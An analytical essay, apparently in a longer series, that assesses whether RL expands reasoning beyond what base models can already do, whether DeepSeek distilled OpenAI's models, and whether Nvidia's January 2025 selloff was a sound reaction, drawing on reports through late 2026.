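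The RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest elementary problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

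DeepSeek had seen something similar in 2024. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL made the model's most common answer more likely to be right, but did not raise its chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts. DeepSeek suggested that RL was bringing out correct answers the model could already produce, rather than improving its fundamental abilities. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that V3's base model already showed the "aha moment", when a model stops to reconsider its approach. DeepSeek had presented this behavior as a striking product of RL.

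Better reliability is still valuable, because a base model that is right once in 128 attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt to trust. Yue and colleagues also ran their mathematics experiments on models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than V3. A closer test of R1 would give V3's base model hundreds of attempts at the problems R1-Zero solves. Yue and colleagues thought that larger-scale RL and training over many turns might produce new abilities, which is close to what Teortaxes proposed.

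Later results have been more encouraging. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded what models could solve. Their own experiments address the problem that a model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer in a group of attempts is wrong. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, the models' average pass@256 had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL alone.

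So the limit can move, but basic GRPO needed help to move it in this experiment. That is closer to Teortaxes's call for engineers to build better tasks than to the claim that GRPO and a strong base model are enough. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also identified a bias in GRPO and proposed a correction that uses fewer tokens, and *GRPO++*, a survey of such fixes, warns that the original version has subtle problems that can hinder large training runs. But Yue and colleagues found that six popular RL algorithms, including GRPO, performed about equally well.

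### What DeepSeek released next

Teortaxes expected "a very smart V3.5 soon" and then "a very polished R2". Branwen's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists neither as a release. It lists R1-0528, an updated R1, in May 2025, V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and a preview of V4 in 2026. According to a June 2025 Reuters headline citing The Information, R2 had stalled because DeepSeek's chief executive balked at its progress.

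Mowshowitz was not very impressed by these models, writing in his headlines that R1-0528 "did not have a moment" and that V3.2 was "okay & cheap but slow". Teortaxes was wrong about what DeepSeek would release, but the delay to R2 doesn't show that RL had reached a ceiling, since a shortage of chips or good training tasks could also have caused the delay. The claim about reaching o3's level in a month is even harder to test, because it depended on compute that Teortaxes thought DeepSeek didn't have.

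### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

If DeepSeek had distilled R1 from OpenAI's models, by training it on their outputs, R1's results would be weaker evidence about RL. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). 404 Media's *openai furious deepseek might have stolen all the data* quotes a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained outputs from OpenAI's models without permission.

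David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But neither he nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot* (2025). No reply from Teortaxes to the allegation has been found.

The public evidence that DeepSeek had trained V3 directly on OpenAI's outputs was weak. When the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was, it said GPT-4 five times. Mowshowitz pointed out that this needn't mean DeepSeek had done so, since the internet is full of text in which an AI says it is GPT-4. DeepSeek later acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added any synthetic data at that stage.

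DeepSeek also described an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before o1. RL alone brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. The base model could not have learned from o1's outputs, so RL can improve reasoning without them. This doesn't prove that R1's training data contained no o1 outputs, but OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the product.

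Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of "distillation attacks" in a 2026 report, which Branwen's directory lists. The report describes more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek would distil a competitor's model, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs to train R1.

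## Was Nvidia's selloff a sound reading of DeepSeek's results?

Nvidia's 17% fall on 27 January 2025 was probably an overreaction. Many investors seem to have concluded that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales, which doesn't follow. Most of the information they were reacting to had also been public for at least a week. There were better reasons to doubt Nvidia's price, though, and the later boom in its sales doesn't prove the sellers wrong.

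### The selloff

The fall cut Nvidia's market value by about $600 billion, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped more than 3%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell 9.2% in its worst day since March 2020, according to Slashdot's summary of a Financial Times report. Short sellers, who profit when prices fall, made $6.75 billion.

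Shares in some power companies fell even further than Nvidia's. By mid-afternoon Constellation Energy had lost 20% of its value and Vistra more than a quarter. Both had soared in 2024 because investors expected AI data centres to need a lot of electricity. Investors now seem to have expected less computing altogether. If they had only feared that a rival would take Nvidia's customers, they would have had little reason to sell these shares, since data centres need power whoever makes the chips.

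The selloff's timing is hard to defend. Mowshowitz pointed out that investors hadn't reacted to V3 or R1, and panicked only after DeepSeek's app topped the download chart. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought the delay showed that the market was inefficient. The app's popularity, even if it was new information, was almost no evidence of how many chips a company needs to train a model. Serving millions of new chatbot users would also require more chips.

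Mowshowitz attributed the fall mostly to mood. He also thought investors who had bought Nvidia with borrowed money had to sell as the price dropped, which pushed it down further. Bitcoin fell about 5% too, though DeepSeek had no obvious bearing on it. Mowshowitz owned Nvidia shares and bought more that day, so he was not a neutral observer.

No post by Teortaxes about Nvidia's share price has turned up. In the posts that Mowshowitz collected around the selloff, Teortaxes defended V3's reported training cost and praised R1 for not flattering its users. Any claim about Teortaxes's view of the selloff is therefore an inference from posts on other subjects.

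### Was cheaper training news?

The case for selling Nvidia ran roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek showed that companies can train good models with fewer chips.
2. Those companies will therefore buy fewer chips.
3. Nvidia will therefore earn less.

The first premise is true, but Dario Amodei argued in an essay later that week that it shouldn't have surprised anyone. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so on that trend it should have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei also thought V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would be normal.

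Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10Ms" and estimated that, on the existing trend of falling costs, a model like V3 would cost about an eighth as much. If "a few $10Ms" means $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, close to the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave for V3's final training run. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best, though he thought it was new for a Chinese company to get there first.

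Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had a reason to play down its achievement, and outsiders can't check his figure for Sonnet. An investor who hadn't known that training costs were falling at this rate learned something from V3, but should then also have learned that Nvidia's sales had grown enormously as they fell.

### Would buyers need fewer chips?

The second premise is the weakest. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited it in response to DeepSeek and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as AI became cheaper.

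Whether this happens depends on how much AI use grows. In an invented example, a company runs a million AI tasks a day on 1,000 chips, and then a better model needs only a tenth of the computing per task.

| | Tasks per day | Chips per million tasks | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After, if use grows 30-fold | 30 million | 100 | 3,000 |
| After, if use cannot grow more than 3-fold | 3 million | 100 | 300 |

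The company needs more chips only if use grows more than tenfold. In the last row, people use AI more than before, but the chipmaker still loses 70% of its sales.

Demand could be capped in this way if AI stopped improving and people had only so many uses for it. One X user doubted that the paradox would apply until AI agents could work without a person supervising each one. Another worry was that models might become efficient enough to run on laptops. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek's best models were nowhere near that, and people would still want large computers for the best results. He expected DeepSeek to increase demand for Nvidia's chips on balance, though he thought Nvidia could sell all it made either way.

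Amodei argued that AI companies want to train the best model they can, rather than a fixed model as cheaply as possible, and that each step up in quality takes several times more computing than the last. A company with $100 million to spend that learns to train its current model for $10 million can keep the other $90 million or put it toward a better model. Amodei expected companies to spend it on better models, and to increase their budgets as well because each dollar now bought more. He thought a fall in Nvidia's shares was the wrong reaction.

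This explains why spending might not fall, but not how long it can keep rising. Companies will increase their budgets only while they expect better models to earn back the cost. An investor who doubted that in January 2025 had a reason to sell, but that reason didn't come from DeepSeek's results.

### Could Nvidia earn less anyway?

Nvidia could also lose money while demand for computing grew, if customers bought chips elsewhere or forced it to cut prices. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst, argued around this time that investors had overestimated Nvidia's protection from competitors. Mowshowitz found this plausible but rejected Emanuel's further conclusion that the industry had bought far too much computing.

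DeepSeek's work was weaker evidence than it seemed of a threat to Cuda, the software platform that ties many AI developers to Nvidia. According to Slashdot, DeepSeek's engineers had shown that they could write code without relying on Cuda. But the V3 technical report describes custom instructions in PTX, a lower-level language that Nvidia also created for its own chips. A company that optimises its code so closely for Nvidia's hardware would find it harder to switch to another chip.

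So far Nvidia has kept its pricing power. It reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, slightly higher than a year before. It expected the margin to fall to 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Tighter export controls were a more direct threat to Nvidia. DeepSeek's success strengthened calls for them, and Amodei wanted the United States to ban sales of the H20 to China too. Nvidia's shares fell again that week, reportedly because the Trump administration was considering such controls. Mowshowitz, who had mocked Monday's panic, thought this decline was justified.

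### DeepSeek's own shortage of chips

Teortaxes thought a lack of computing power was holding DeepSeek back. Soon after R1's release, in a post reproduced in *On DeepSeek's r1*, the account wrote that the next step was "putting together that 32,000-node cluster and going BRRRR". DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, in 256 machines of eight chips each. The new cluster would have been 125 times as large if a node is one such machine, or about 16 times as large if Teortaxes meant 32,000 single chips.

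This implies that Teortaxes would have rejected the second premise. On this account, DeepSeek had done the most to save on chips and also had the greatest need for more of them. But American rules barred it from buying the best chips, so its needs couldn't simply become sales for Nvidia. For Nvidia to benefit, companies that were free to buy its chips had to conclude that they needed more of them too.

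Teortaxes did not expect China's government to solve the shortage. In the same post, the account wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "is blind to this and will remain blind", and joked that one could model the party as part of a clever scheme by Washington. "This" probably means how much DeepSeek could do with more compute, since the account had just written that DeepSeek could then build an o3-level model in a month.

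The prediction that the party would stay blind looks wrong, at least about AI in general. Within days of the selloff, the state-owned Bank of China announced $137 billion of investment in AI. But money alone couldn't get DeepSeek the chips that the United States wouldn't let it have. Mowshowitz suggested a different reason the party might hold back. DeepSeek said it wanted to give everyone open-source AGI, and a government that wants to stay in control may dislike a powerful model that anyone can run uncensored.

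### Chip sales and export controls since 2025

Demand for Nvidia's chips did not shrink. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Total revenue was about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier.

Large technology companies are still the biggest buyers. During the selloff, a Slashdot commenter pointed out that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Meta $65 billion. In that one quarter of 2026, Nvidia's sales to "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres, came to $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer, nearly as much as Meta had planned to spend in all of 2025. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, so export controls were a real threat, but growth elsewhere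 was much larger.

Chinese companies also still depend on large amounts of computing. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to restrict their access to advanced US chips in data centres outside China, where they had been able to use Nvidia's processors without importing them. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses this access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same problem.

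These reports support Teortaxes's view that compute holds Chinese companies back, though the delays they describe are at DeepSeek's rivals. They also count against the idea that efficient training makes chips unnecessary, because if it did, losing access to foreign data centres would hardly matter to Moonshot.

Efficiency can still replace some of the missing chips. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Chinese developers also distil American models to help offset the chip restrictions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). But American companies have made distillation harder, which is another reason for Z.AI's delay.

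### Does the boom prove the sellers wrong?

A share price reflects what investors think might happen, weighted by how likely they think it is. Suppose Nvidia would be worth $4 trillion if spending on AI kept growing and $1.5 trillion if it collapsed. An investor who saw a 20% chance of a collapse would value the company at $3.5 trillion, roughly its value before the selloff. If the investor raised that chance to 44%, the valuation would fall to $2.9 trillion. Continued growth would still be the more likely outcome, so the boom that followed doesn't prove that the lower price was wrong.

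The boom may also have had causes that nobody could have known about in January 2025. And Nvidia might have sold even more chips if models had not become cheaper to train.

Nvidia's later share price doesn't settle the question either. During trading on 4 December 2026 the company was worth $3.30 trillion, according to a bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). That was above its value after the January 2025 selloff but below its value before it, despite the huge growth in sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost about $800 billion of value in one week that November, when Huang, its chief executive, resigned. By 20 November the shares had fallen more than 29% in three weeks, even though Nvidia's latest results were strong, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit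 Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

The better argument against the sellers uses only what they could have known at the time. In the invented example, the chance of a collapse more than doubles over a weekend. But V3's training cost and R1 were already public, and neither gave much reason to think AI companies would want less computing power.
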